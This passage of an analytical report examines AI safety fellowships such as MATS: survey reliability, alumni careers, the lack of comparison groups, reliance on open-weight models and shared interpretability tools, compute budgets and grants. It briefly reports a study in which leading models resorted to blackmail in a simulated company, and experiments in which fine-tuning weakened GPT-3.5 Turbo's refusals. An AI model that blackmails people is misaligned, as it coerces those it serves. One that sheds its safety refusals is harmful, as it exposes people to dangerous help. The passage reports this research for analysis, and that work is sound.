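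The publication tracker can be used to check whether successful alumni were more likely to reply. In the sixth and seventh cohorts, 74% of respondents reported a publication, and the tracker later listed one for 76% of all fellows. The tracker covers several more months, which may hide some bias, but respondents don't seem to have been very unrepresentative on this measure. The employment figures could be more biased, since alumni who left the field may have more reason to ignore an email from MATS than those who merely have no paper.

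The survey's employment figures are also unreliable. The table lists about 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier laboratory (100% in cohort 8.1). These can't both describe people's main jobs, and the accompanying text gives the share at safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more. Someone probably coded the answers wrongly. Until MATS corrects the table, it is a poor basis for estimating how many alumni work at AI companies.

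The survey also asked how MATS had helped. The author's summary describes connections and a stronger résumé as the main benefits and adds that alumni named skills less often. The table has skills first:

| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
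| Other | 6 |

The résumé, connections and references received 75 mentions in total, so the summary is defensible if it treats them as a single benefit. But some people chose more than one, so the 75 mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people. The 2024 survey is consistent with the table. When asked how MATS had helped them get through hiring rounds, 49% of alumni named skills and 38% named credentials that employers recognise.

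Programmes tend to summarise careers with a single high percentage. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs says 90%, as it did in at least two earlier calls for applications, although its pool of alumni had grown in the meantime. Neither programme explains in these announcements how many alumni it traced or whether it counts temporary posts. Pivotal does include a temporary post, Anthropic's fellowship, in its list of places where its alumni have gone on to work.

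### People who take several fellowships

A dataset compiled by hand from LinkedIn covers 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal, GovAI and Apart. About 80% of the alumni appeared to be working in AI safety. The compiler estimated this quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and thinks the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field may also be less likely to list a fellowship on their profiles. The 80% and MATS's own figure could both be too high for this reason, so the 80% supports MATS's figure less than it appears to.

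The dataset is more useful for tracing people from one programme to another. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 must be in both groups.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another one before | Did another one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
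| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

ERA seems to lead to other fellowships, while MATS is more often the last one people do. The figures in the final column will rise as people who were still in a programme when the data was collected move on. People are also less likely to list minor or part-time programmes, so the true figures in both columns are probably higher.

One person in ten takes a second programme of similar seniority. Some in the field think this is wasteful when so many applicants can't get into any programme. But moving into research from another career often takes six months or more, and two short fellowships may be no worse than one long one. Undergraduates do several internships for similar reasons. It would be more worrying if people took a second fellowship only because they couldn't find a job, but the dataset doesn't show which fellows did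 so and which wanted a different mentor.

### The missing comparison

None of these figures measures counterfactual impact, the difference between what participants achieved and what they would have achieved without the programme. A programme that admits only people who would have published anyway could report excellent results while having no effect.

Programmes have mostly tried to measure their effect by asking participants. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" could mean only a small chance. On a more specific question, 10% thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. One respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A former Apart fellow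 credits Apart with one and a half to two years of career progress.

The Apollo claim is fairly credible, because a founder knows where the founding team met. It is much harder to judge how much a programme contributed to an ordinary paper, and people who enjoyed the programme may give it too much credit. A few alumni gave less flattering answers. One said that without the programme they would probably have spent more time improving their programming. Another would probably not have gone into technical research, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. A third found the experience slightly negative and became less involved in the field.

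*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of the 17 programmes it examined had published a comparison group, whether matched, randomised or made up of rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Yet most of these programmes score their applicants, reject the great majority of them and keep their contact details, so they already have what they need for a comparison.

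The obvious comparison group is near misses, which *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* defines as people who would have suited the programme but didn't get in because it was full. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more applicants. It could follow both groups for two years without relying on surveys, because publications and most jobs are public.

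Suppose 69% of fellows published, as did 45% of applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme's effect would be the difference, 24 percentage points. Of 120 fellows, about 83 would have published, but the programme would account for only about 29 of them.

The two groups would not be identical, since mentors preferred the people who got offers, and application data do predict later publication to some extent. MATS could reduce this problem by comparing the last person each stream accepted with the first person it put on the waiting list. If choices near the cutoff are as noisy as MATS's own analysis suggests, those pairs should be very similar, which would make the comparison more trustworthy.

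With only about 120 fellows and 63 near misses, though, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points either way. Pooling three cohorts of that size would cut it to about 9, but using only the closest pairs would increase it again. Many near misses would also find places at Astra, LASR Labs or Pivotal. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds over the next best option, which is what someone funding MATS needs to know, but it would understate the value of having fellowships at all.

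Randomising the last few places would remove most of the doubt about selection. Athey and Palikot (2022) assigned places at random in two programmes that helped women in Poland move into technology jobs. Both had more applicants than places, so this did not mean turning away more people than usual. One programme, which paired each woman with an experienced professional, raised the chance of finding a technology job within four months, but 29% of the women who were not given a place found such a job anyway. Counting all participants who got jobs would therefore overstate the programme's effect.

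AI Safety Camp has come closest to an outside assessment, though it paid for the work itself. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used surveys and tracked participants, and estimated that 5 to 10% of them plausibly become AI safety researchers. This is far below MATS's 80%, but the camp is part-time and open to beginners, while many MATS fellows were already on their way into the field. The camp's effect per dollar could therefore be larger than its figure suggests, and MATS's smaller, but neither program has a comparison group to test this.

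### Too many researchers for too few posts

Critics, some of whom run talent programmes, argue that the pipeline trains far more researchers than employers can hire. The figures partly support this. If the permanent technical workforce keeps growing by about 21% a year, it will add roughly 130 to 160 posts annually. The full-time fellowships supply an estimated 350 to 500 people a year doing technical safety research, or two to four for each new post, not counting applicants who never did a fellowship. There would also be some vacancies when staff leave, and some at universities and other employers not included in the workforce count.

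According to interviews MATS held in late 2025, employers also have little time to supervise junior staff, and the leading AI companies usually transfer their own engineers into roles that involve putting safety methods into products. Those transfers close off one of the larger sources of jobs for fellows.

Most alumni are said to find work in AI safety, but that includes people living on six-month grants and, apparently, people on another fellowship. In the 2024 survey, more than a third of the alumni counted as working on alignment were independent researchers. One of them had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Researchers in that position can stay in the field only as long as funders keep renewing their grants.

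A better argument for training more people than the field can hire is that fellowships help employers choose. Employers told MATS that the most useful evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a researcher the employer trusts, and a fellowship provides both. If good researchers are hard to recognise in advance, employers may need to watch three people work to hire the right one. This benefits the employer and perhaps the field. The two who aren't hired bear much of the burden, although they may leave with a paper and useful skills.

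If the main purpose is to choose people, three months of research is an expensive way to do it. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce little research. Others wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, so that employers who don't know the mentor would take the recommendation seriously. That would be cheap, and it would help fellows whose mentors are less well known.

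Alumni can also create jobs by founding organisations. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded one, and some of these organisations, such as Apollo, now employ other researchers. But new organisations need experienced people and funding as much as they need junior researchers, so they ease the job shortage only if funding for the field keeps growing.

Some posts stay vacant for months, so a shortage of posts can't be the whole explanation. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 25 interviews with employers, recruiters and professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Another routinely found at least 20 people per round who immediately looked qualified. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Several interviewees thought organisations would rather leave a post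 empty than risk a bad hire. Most of the candidates were experienced professionals from policy, operations and technology, so their difficulties may not match those of a young researcher with a few interpretability papers. Still, if employers are this cautious, more fellows or funding won't fill posts quickly.

Others agree that the field needs more people but think it is training the wrong ones. On the broadest count, 2,000 to 2,500 people may finish research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 from programmes for managers, operations staff and other non-researchers. Organisations report that non-research posts are among the hardest to fill, and that they struggle to take on more researchers without people in those posts. Kairos and Constellation planned a three-month residency for 15 to 30 non-researchers in the summer of 2026.

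## Dependence on open-weight models and shared tools

Fellows and independent researchers can rarely afford to train a large language model, so most of their interpretability work depends on open-weight models. A researcher who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model on her own machine, record its internal activity, change that activity and see whether the output changes.

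Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, did all of this with Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google. They prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its most likely answer was "Austin". They found a group of active features that seemed to represent Texas. If the model identifies the state before retrieving its capital, swapping in another state should change the answer. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and set a group of California features to ten times their original level. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

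Someone who asked a closed chatbot the same question would see only "Austin". She could ask it how it reached that answer, but its explanation might be wrong, and she couldn't remove "Texas" from the model's internal steps to check.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | What a researcher can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type prompts and read the answers | ChatGPT |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of prompts automatically, adjust some settings, sometimes fine-tune the model | GPT-4, Claude 3 |
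| Open weights | Record and change internal activity, fine-tune by any method, keep a fixed copy | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| Open weights, training data and checkpoints | Also trace behaviour to the training data and watch it develop | Pythia, OLMo |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developers saved at intervals during training.

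How much access a researcher needs depends on what she wants to claim. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that a closed model is enough for an existence proof, which shows only that something can happen. The fellows' study in which leading models resorted to blackmail is an example, because a few transcripts are enough to show that a model can do this.

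Measuring how often a closed model does something, or comparing it with another model, is harder. Companies update their models, sometimes without notice. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. OpenAI has since retired both those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A closed product may also include hidden instructions, filters or a calculator, and outsiders can't tell which part produced an answer. Many products return only text, without the probabilities that Hanna and colleagues used to measure the effect of swapping the states.

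Open weights solve these problems for someone with enough computing power, but they are not always enough to explain why a model developed a habit. A researcher might find features that are active when a model flatters its user, but she would need the training data to find out which examples led to the flattery. Developers of open-weight models usually keep that data private. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its OLMo models, is one of the exceptions.

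Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly work with the same levels of access as other outsiders.

### How research papers use open and closed models

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has studied what researchers do with open and closed models. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family, 557 in all. Of these, 258 required the weights, and the rest only mentioned a model or only prompted it. They also reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, and found that 129 used one of these closed models.

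| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 open-model papers | Possible with closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on new examples or by a new method | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examination | Study its parameters and internal activity | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compression | Make it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | No |
| Modification | Alter it in other ways, such as editing a layer | 16% | No |
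| Continued pretraining | Extend its general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge it with other models or connect it to them | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how it runs on different processors | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Give it inputs and study its outputs | Not counted | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways.

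All 129 closed-model papers involved prompting, and none fine-tuned GPT-4 or Claude 3. In a separate search, Miller and colleagues found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's interface. That interface accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, half the limit earlier in the study. Researchers could choose a few settings and see some measures of training progress, but they could not see anything inside the model.

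The study excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so the table's percentages for open models don't show how common each use is in open-model research as a whole. The result for closed models is more reliable because the selection didn't exclude papers that did more than prompt. However, it covers papers from 2022 to 2024, and OpenAI has added fine-tuning methods since then. The sample also covers AI research in general, and only about 70 of the papers fall under examination, the category closest to interpretability.

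Limited access to a model is enough for some important safety research. In one paper in the CSET study, researchers used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on a large set of harmless examples also unintentionally weakened its refusals. An independent researcher could run experiments like these without owning a powerful processor.

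### How Anthropic's attribution graphs became a public tool

Attribution graphs, which partially map how a model reached an output, show how a method can pass from a company to outside researchers. Anthropic introduced them in March 2025 in two papers, one of which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the work on Haiku because its weights are private.

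To make a graph, researchers need a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates one part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and does so through features that people can try to interpret. If *h* is the list of numbers entering the MLP, the transcoder computes

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

predicted output = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The transcoder learns the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offsets *b*₁ and *b*₂ in training. The list *z* holds the features, and *f* ensures that none of them is negative. *z* is often at least 32 times as long as *h*, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero for any given input, so each active feature is more likely to stand for a single idea.

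The software runs the model on a prompt and records the active features. It then freezes the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and words, so the software can calculate each contribution exactly. It adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and removes weak connections. A researcher looks at the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, names the feature, and tests her interpretation by changing the feature's value, as in the Dallas example.

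Two of Anthropic's fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open-source version of the company's circuit-tracing tools for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it on 29 May, less than three months after the company's first cohort of fellows began. Two Anthropic researchers mentored the project, and Decode Research connected the software to its website, Neuronpedia, where people can make attribution graphs without writing code. The transcoders that the software uses for Gemma models came from Google DeepMind's earlier release, Gemma Scope.

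The software soon worked with larger models:

| Date | Development | Largest model with ready-made transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First release, for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 | 2 billion parameters |
| August 2025 | Version 0.2 | 4 billion (Qwen3) |
| November 2025 | Paper at an interpretability workshop | 14 billion (Qwen3) |
| 2026 | Support for Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss | 27 billion (Gemma 3) |

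The August figures come from Lin (2025), *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, and the 2026 figures come from the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Since January 2026, the software has also worked with any model in Transformers, the most widely used open library of language models, once someone supplies a short description of the model's parts. Users still need transcoders for the model.

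Other groups took up the method within weeks. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organisations described several reimplementations. EleutherAI had written its own software, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used attribution graphs to study how GPT-2 computes whether one number is greater than another. By then people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, about 100 a day since the release, though many were probably made by curious visitors rather than for research.

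The joint post also described the method's weaknesses. A graph explains one prompt at a time, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task did not show this structure and showed something more like a lookup table. In many graphs, error nodes also hid the important steps.

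Later work addressed some of these problems. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai extended the graphs to cover attention, which the original method holds fixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the need for transcoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a model's own MLP neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits using the neurons directly. If their result holds widely, researchers could skip training transcoders, which is expensive. Their software nonetheless adapts circuit-tracer's interactive display, according to Transluce's *ADAG*.

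The circuit-tracer paper lists Hanna under the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski under Anthropic, so counting papers by affiliation would miss the fellowship behind it.

### The main shared models and tools

| Name | What it provides | Who made or maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with training data and checkpoints | EleutherAI |
| TransformerLens | Software for reading and changing a model's internal activity | Created by Neel Nanda; Joseph Bloom is also credited |
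| NNsight | Similar software that works with more kinds of model | National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) |
| NDIF | Remote servers on which researchers can study the internals of open models | A research project whose team includes the computer scientist David Bau |
| Gemma Scope | Trained autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma Scope 2 | The same for all sizes of Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind |
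| SAELens | Software for training and using sparse autoencoders | Decode Research, mainly David Chanin |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs | Begun by Anthropic's fellows, now part of Decode Research |
| Neuronpedia | A website for browsing features, making graphs and steering models | Decode Research |

The trained tools can take far more resources to produce than the software. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), as quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, announced a suite that required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as it reads a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes more than 130 terabytes, so Gemma Scope 2 needed roughly 850 times as much. Outsiders can avoid some of this storage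 by processing the activity in small batches, but few fellows could produce anything of that size in a few months. The suite includes more than 64 million features across ten models, all free to use, according to Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*.

Someone who traces a Gemma 2 prompt on Neuronpedia relies on a model from Google, transcoders from Google DeepMind, a method from Anthropic and a website run by Decode Research, which had about two people in 2025. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia, and its supporters include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. If the money ran out or a few key people left, many projects would lose tools they use every day. The software is open source, so others could take it over, but they would need time to learn it and money for servers.

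Errors in shared tools can also affect many projects at once. In January 2026, Decode Research reported in release notes that circuit-tracer had overstated the unexplained part of some Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 graphs. Anyone who had used those graphs to judge how well the method worked might have been too pessimistic. Sharing the tool probably also helped people find the bug, since the same error in private software could go unnoticed by anyone else.

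It also isn't always clear who is responsible for maintaining a tool. Version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer on PyPI came from a GitHub user's own copy of the code, not Decode Research's. People who install it from PyPI depend on an individual to keep the package current and secure.

### Research follows the available tools

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's catalogue listed 43 models. Google had made 21 of them and the Chinese company Alibaba 12, together just over three quarters. Meta and OpenAI had made three each, the Allen Institute two, and EleutherAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek one each. Most of the models were small. Apart from DeepSeek's, the largest was a Llama with 70 billion parameters, and the next largest had 32 billion.

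A fellow with three months for a project has good reason to choose a model from this list. With Gemma 2, she can use existing transcoders and labelled features, and run circuit-tracer on a free Google Colab processor. She might spend most of the fellowship preparing to do the research if she chose a model without such tools. The availability of tools probably affects which questions people study as well as which models, since they can only look for behaviour that the model shows.

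Older models also remain popular long after better ones appear. GPT-2 was the most downloaded model in 2024 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Miller and colleagues. They found 1,163 papers that named GPT-2 in the title or abstract and had at least two citations, compared with 522 for Llama 2 and 226 for Llama 3. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so it had several more years to accumulate papers, and many of them may mention it without using it. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2's smallest version.

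Tools explain only part of this concentration, because developers also make tools for models that are already popular, and researchers with little money would choose small models anyway. But companies clearly influence which methods become easy to use. Seven of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features most prominently came from Anthropic, its fellows or Google DeepMind.

However, relying on the same few models and tools has a large benefit. When two teams study the same model with the same features, a disagreement between them is more likely to come from their methods or reasoning. In the joint project of August 2025, four teams divided the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. If each had used a different model, they could not have told whether a transcoder did better because of its design or because its model was easier to explain. Sceptics can also download the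 model and repeat an experiment, which matters especially for fellows because they have no reputation for readers to rely on.

Researchers could keep most of this benefit and reduce the drawbacks by repeating important results on a second family of models. A fellow who finds something in Gemma could spend the last two weeks of her project checking whether it also holds in Qwen or Llama. Tools now exist for all three, so the check takes much less work than it did in 2024.

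### Whether findings apply to frontier systems

Most concern about advanced AI is about the strongest models, which are nearly all closed. Outsiders can study how these models behave but not what happens inside them. If a closed model resorts to blackmail in a simulated company, a fellow can reproduce the behaviour through an interface, but to look inside a model for the cause, she has to find an open one that does the same thing and assume that both do it for similar reasons.

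Work on attribution graphs gives some evidence about this assumption, although it tested whether findings carry over from a larger model to smaller ones. Anthropic's staff found mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and outsiders then looked for them in open models. Hanna and colleagues found two of them in Gemma 2: the intermediate "Texas" step, and a separation between the idea a model is expressing and the language it is using. When they suppressed the features for Spanish, Gemma 2 finished a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

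Other findings were harder to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues reported that mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. A later Anthropic method, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's internal activity into readable text. A contributor trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In July 2026 Neuronpedia found this autoencoder surprisingly good at simple concepts, but could not use it to reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning ahead when writing poetry. The small model may not plan, or the autoencoder may have failed to detect the planning.

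These comparisons suggest that simple mechanisms often exist in models of very different sizes, while more complex ones may appear only in larger models. This is a problem for alignment research because planning and deception, which are among the behaviors researchers most need to detect, may depend on complex mechanisms. Finding no sign of long-term planning in a model with 2 billion parameters is therefore very weak evidence about whether a frontier model plans.

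Advice about methods may not carry over from one model to another, even when both are small. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders with an extra direct connection from input to output were no better than ordinary ones in GPT-2, but seemed to have some advantage in a Llama model with a billion parameters. Someone who had tested only GPT-2 might have abandoned the extra connection.

Behaviour is easier to compare, because researchers can run the same experiment on open and closed models. In the study of harmful fine-tuning, both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama 2 became less likely to refuse. Another paper in the CSET sample described the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The effect appeared in both GPT-3 and Llama 1. Agreement between models of similar age is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the results hold for models several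 generations later.

The gap in size has narrowed: the largest model with ready-made transcoders for circuit-tracer grew from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters in about a year. Open models are also improving quickly, and the best trail the strongest closed models by roughly 3 to 12 months. But a model becomes much more useful for interpretability once someone has trained tools for it, which takes time. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and the tools for it, Gemma Scope 2, nine months later. Most models in Neuronpedia's catalogue are also far smaller than the best open ones. A lack of tools and processors for large open models therefore limits many outsiders more than a lack of weights does.

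### If companies stop releasing models

No company has to keep publishing weights. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 but not GPT-3, and took years to release another open-weight language model. Neuronpedia's catalogue includes Google and Alibaba models from 2026, but its newest Meta model is Llama 3.3, from December 2024.

If a company stopped releasing open-weight models, researchers could continue existing work with the copies they had downloaded, if the licence allowed it. Michaelov and colleagues recommend storing a copy for this reason. The damage would build up slowly, as the models available to outsiders fell further behind those in use. Relying on a closed interface is riskier in the short term, because its owner can retire a model or change the rules during a project.

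The strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, and 13 of the 43 models in Neuronpedia's catalogue are Chinese. This makes little difference to most experiments, because the same software works on any model with a similar design. Alibaba has also published its own autoencoders for Qwen. But new restrictions in China or the United States could cut researchers off from future releases, and some employers may forbid staff to use Chinese models. Results about honesty or refusal could also partly reflect how a Chinese developer trained its model to handle political subjects, though a model trained to avoid certain facts is a good test of methods for detecting concealment.

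American developers still release models of the sizes that interpretability researchers mostly use. Gemma 4 goes up to 31 billion parameters and OLMo 3 to 32 billion, about the same as the largest Qwen models in the catalogue. If Chinese releases stopped, most current projects could switch to the American models with some delay. Researchers who want to study open models close to the frontier would lose much more.

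Companies could reduce this dependence by letting outsiders run experiments on closed models without handing over the weights. NDIF already does something similar for open models. A researcher sends instructions to a remote server, which runs the model, makes the requested changes and returns the results. Miller and colleagues think companies limit such access to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue. A company might accept the risk for a small number of vetted researchers, most obviously its own fellows at first.

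## Stipends, compute budgets and cloud credits

Researchers need money for living expenses and computing power, even when they use open-weight models that are free to download. Full-time fellowships cover both, and the amounts have risen quickly. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute over twelve weeks. In its ten-week autumn programme, it paid $5,000 a month and allowed $8,000 a month for compute. From January, fellows in technical streams will get $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for compute, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. That maximum is about four times the monthly compute budget in the summer.

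| Programme | Stipend | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month in technical streams, $8,000 in others |
| Anthropic Fellows | Given in the job description | About $15,000 a month |
| Astra Fellowship, early 2026 | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month for empirical research |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly, amount not announced | Credits for OpenAI's interface, amount not announced |

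Astra seems to pay more than MATS, but MATS also provides housing, travel, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Constellation doesn't list housing among Astra's benefits. MATS's winter stipend is $1,600 a week, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, or about $6,900 per calendar month. That is $1,500 a month less than Astra's, a difference that rent in Berkeley could easily use up. For a 40-hour week, the MATS stipend works out to $40 an hour, the same rate it paid before cutting the stipend to $30 in 2023, although $40 buys less now. A fellow who stays for a six-month extension, at $7,680 a month, would receive about $65,000 over nine months.

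OpenAI expects fellows who receive its stipend and credits to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the fellowship.

### What a fellow's compute budget buys

Over the 68 days of the autumn programme, each MATS fellow had a stipend of about $11,000 and a compute budget of about $18,000. The total of about $29,000 doesn't include housing, travel, offices or staff. At that rate, 120 fellows, the size of the summer cohort, would cost about $3.5 million. On the winter terms, the same number could cost up to $8.1 million, since each could receive $19,200 in stipend and $48,000 in compute.

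Suppose the autumn fellow rents H100 processors at $3 an hour, an assumed price because rates vary by provider and contract. Her $18,000 buys 6,000 hours, enough to run between three and four processors day and night for the whole programme. At $2 an hour she would get 9,000 hours, and at $4 she would get 4,500. A winter fellow with the maximum budget could run an eight-processor server almost continuously for twelve weeks.

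The number of hours an experiment needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text:

Hours = *k* × *N* × *D* ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁷)

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The factor *k* is about 2 for running the model on the text and about 6 for training the model on it. The divisor is the number of useful operations an H100 performs in an hour at a fifth of its theoretical speed, which is realistic for unoptimised research code.

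For example, a fellow might want to train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a model with 9 billion parameters, using 4 billion tokens. Running the model on this text takes 2 × (9 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) operations, or 100 hours. The autoencoder has about 500 million parameters, and training it takes another 17 hours. The total is 117 hours, or about $350.

The other rows of the table use the same method, except that the evaluations assume a company charges $5 per million tokens its model reads and $25 per million it writes.

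| Experiment | H100 hours | Cost | Share of an $18,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sparse autoencoder, as above | 117 | $350 | 2% |
| One for each of the model's 42 layers, trained separately | 4,900 | $14,700 | 82% |
| Fine-tuning a model of 32 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 27 | $80 | Under 1% |
| Thirty such runs, to compare ten methods three times each | 800 | $2,400 | 13% |
| Testing one closed model in 20,000 conversations of 12,000 tokens | – | $2,000 | 11% |
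| The same test on 16 closed models | – | $32,000 | 178% |
| Training a model of 8 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 | $3 million | Over 160 times the budget |

Most fellowship projects should fit within these budgets, even with several failed attempts. A fellow skilled enough to write software that reads the text once and trains all 42 autoencoders together can cut the cost from $14,700 to about $2,400. An independent researcher could pay for a few fine-tuning runs herself, although full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model needs about eight processors at once. Evaluations become expensive faster than people expect, because the cost grows with the number of models, scenarios and repetitions, and each attempt in a test of an AI agent can use far more than 12,000 tokens.

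Training a competitive model still costs far more than a fellow or small team can afford, and so does work on the scale of Gemma Scope 2. Storing that project's 110 petabytes of data would cost $2.2 million a month at $20 per terabyte. The autumn fellow could afford to study one of the strongest open-weight models for about 16 days, because a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 H100s just to hold it in memory, at a total of $48 an hour.

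More money would not give an independent researcher access to a closed model's internals. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. It argued that they have more to offer on theory and on ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

### The Alignment Project

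The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the largest open call for people outside fellowships, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, foundations and companies. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the new fund was worth $20 million, while Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's count.

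By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded, not much more than MATS's acceptance rate. The average award was about £450,000. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

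Independent teams could apply, but the terms suited universities better. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases (UK AI Security Institute, *How to apply*). A university can cover a salary until the money arrives, but a researcher living on her savings may not be able to. The three projects the institute publicised were led by LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, by economists at Yale and MIT, and by physicists at Stanford.

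The government had also promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer more academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). Its smaller Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000, but only to academic institutions and nonprofits (*Grants*). Independent researchers who missed the 2025 deadline have therefore had no comparable public fund to apply to since.

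### Personal grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, was for years the obvious place for an individual to apply. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an average of about $43,000 each. It typically gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025.

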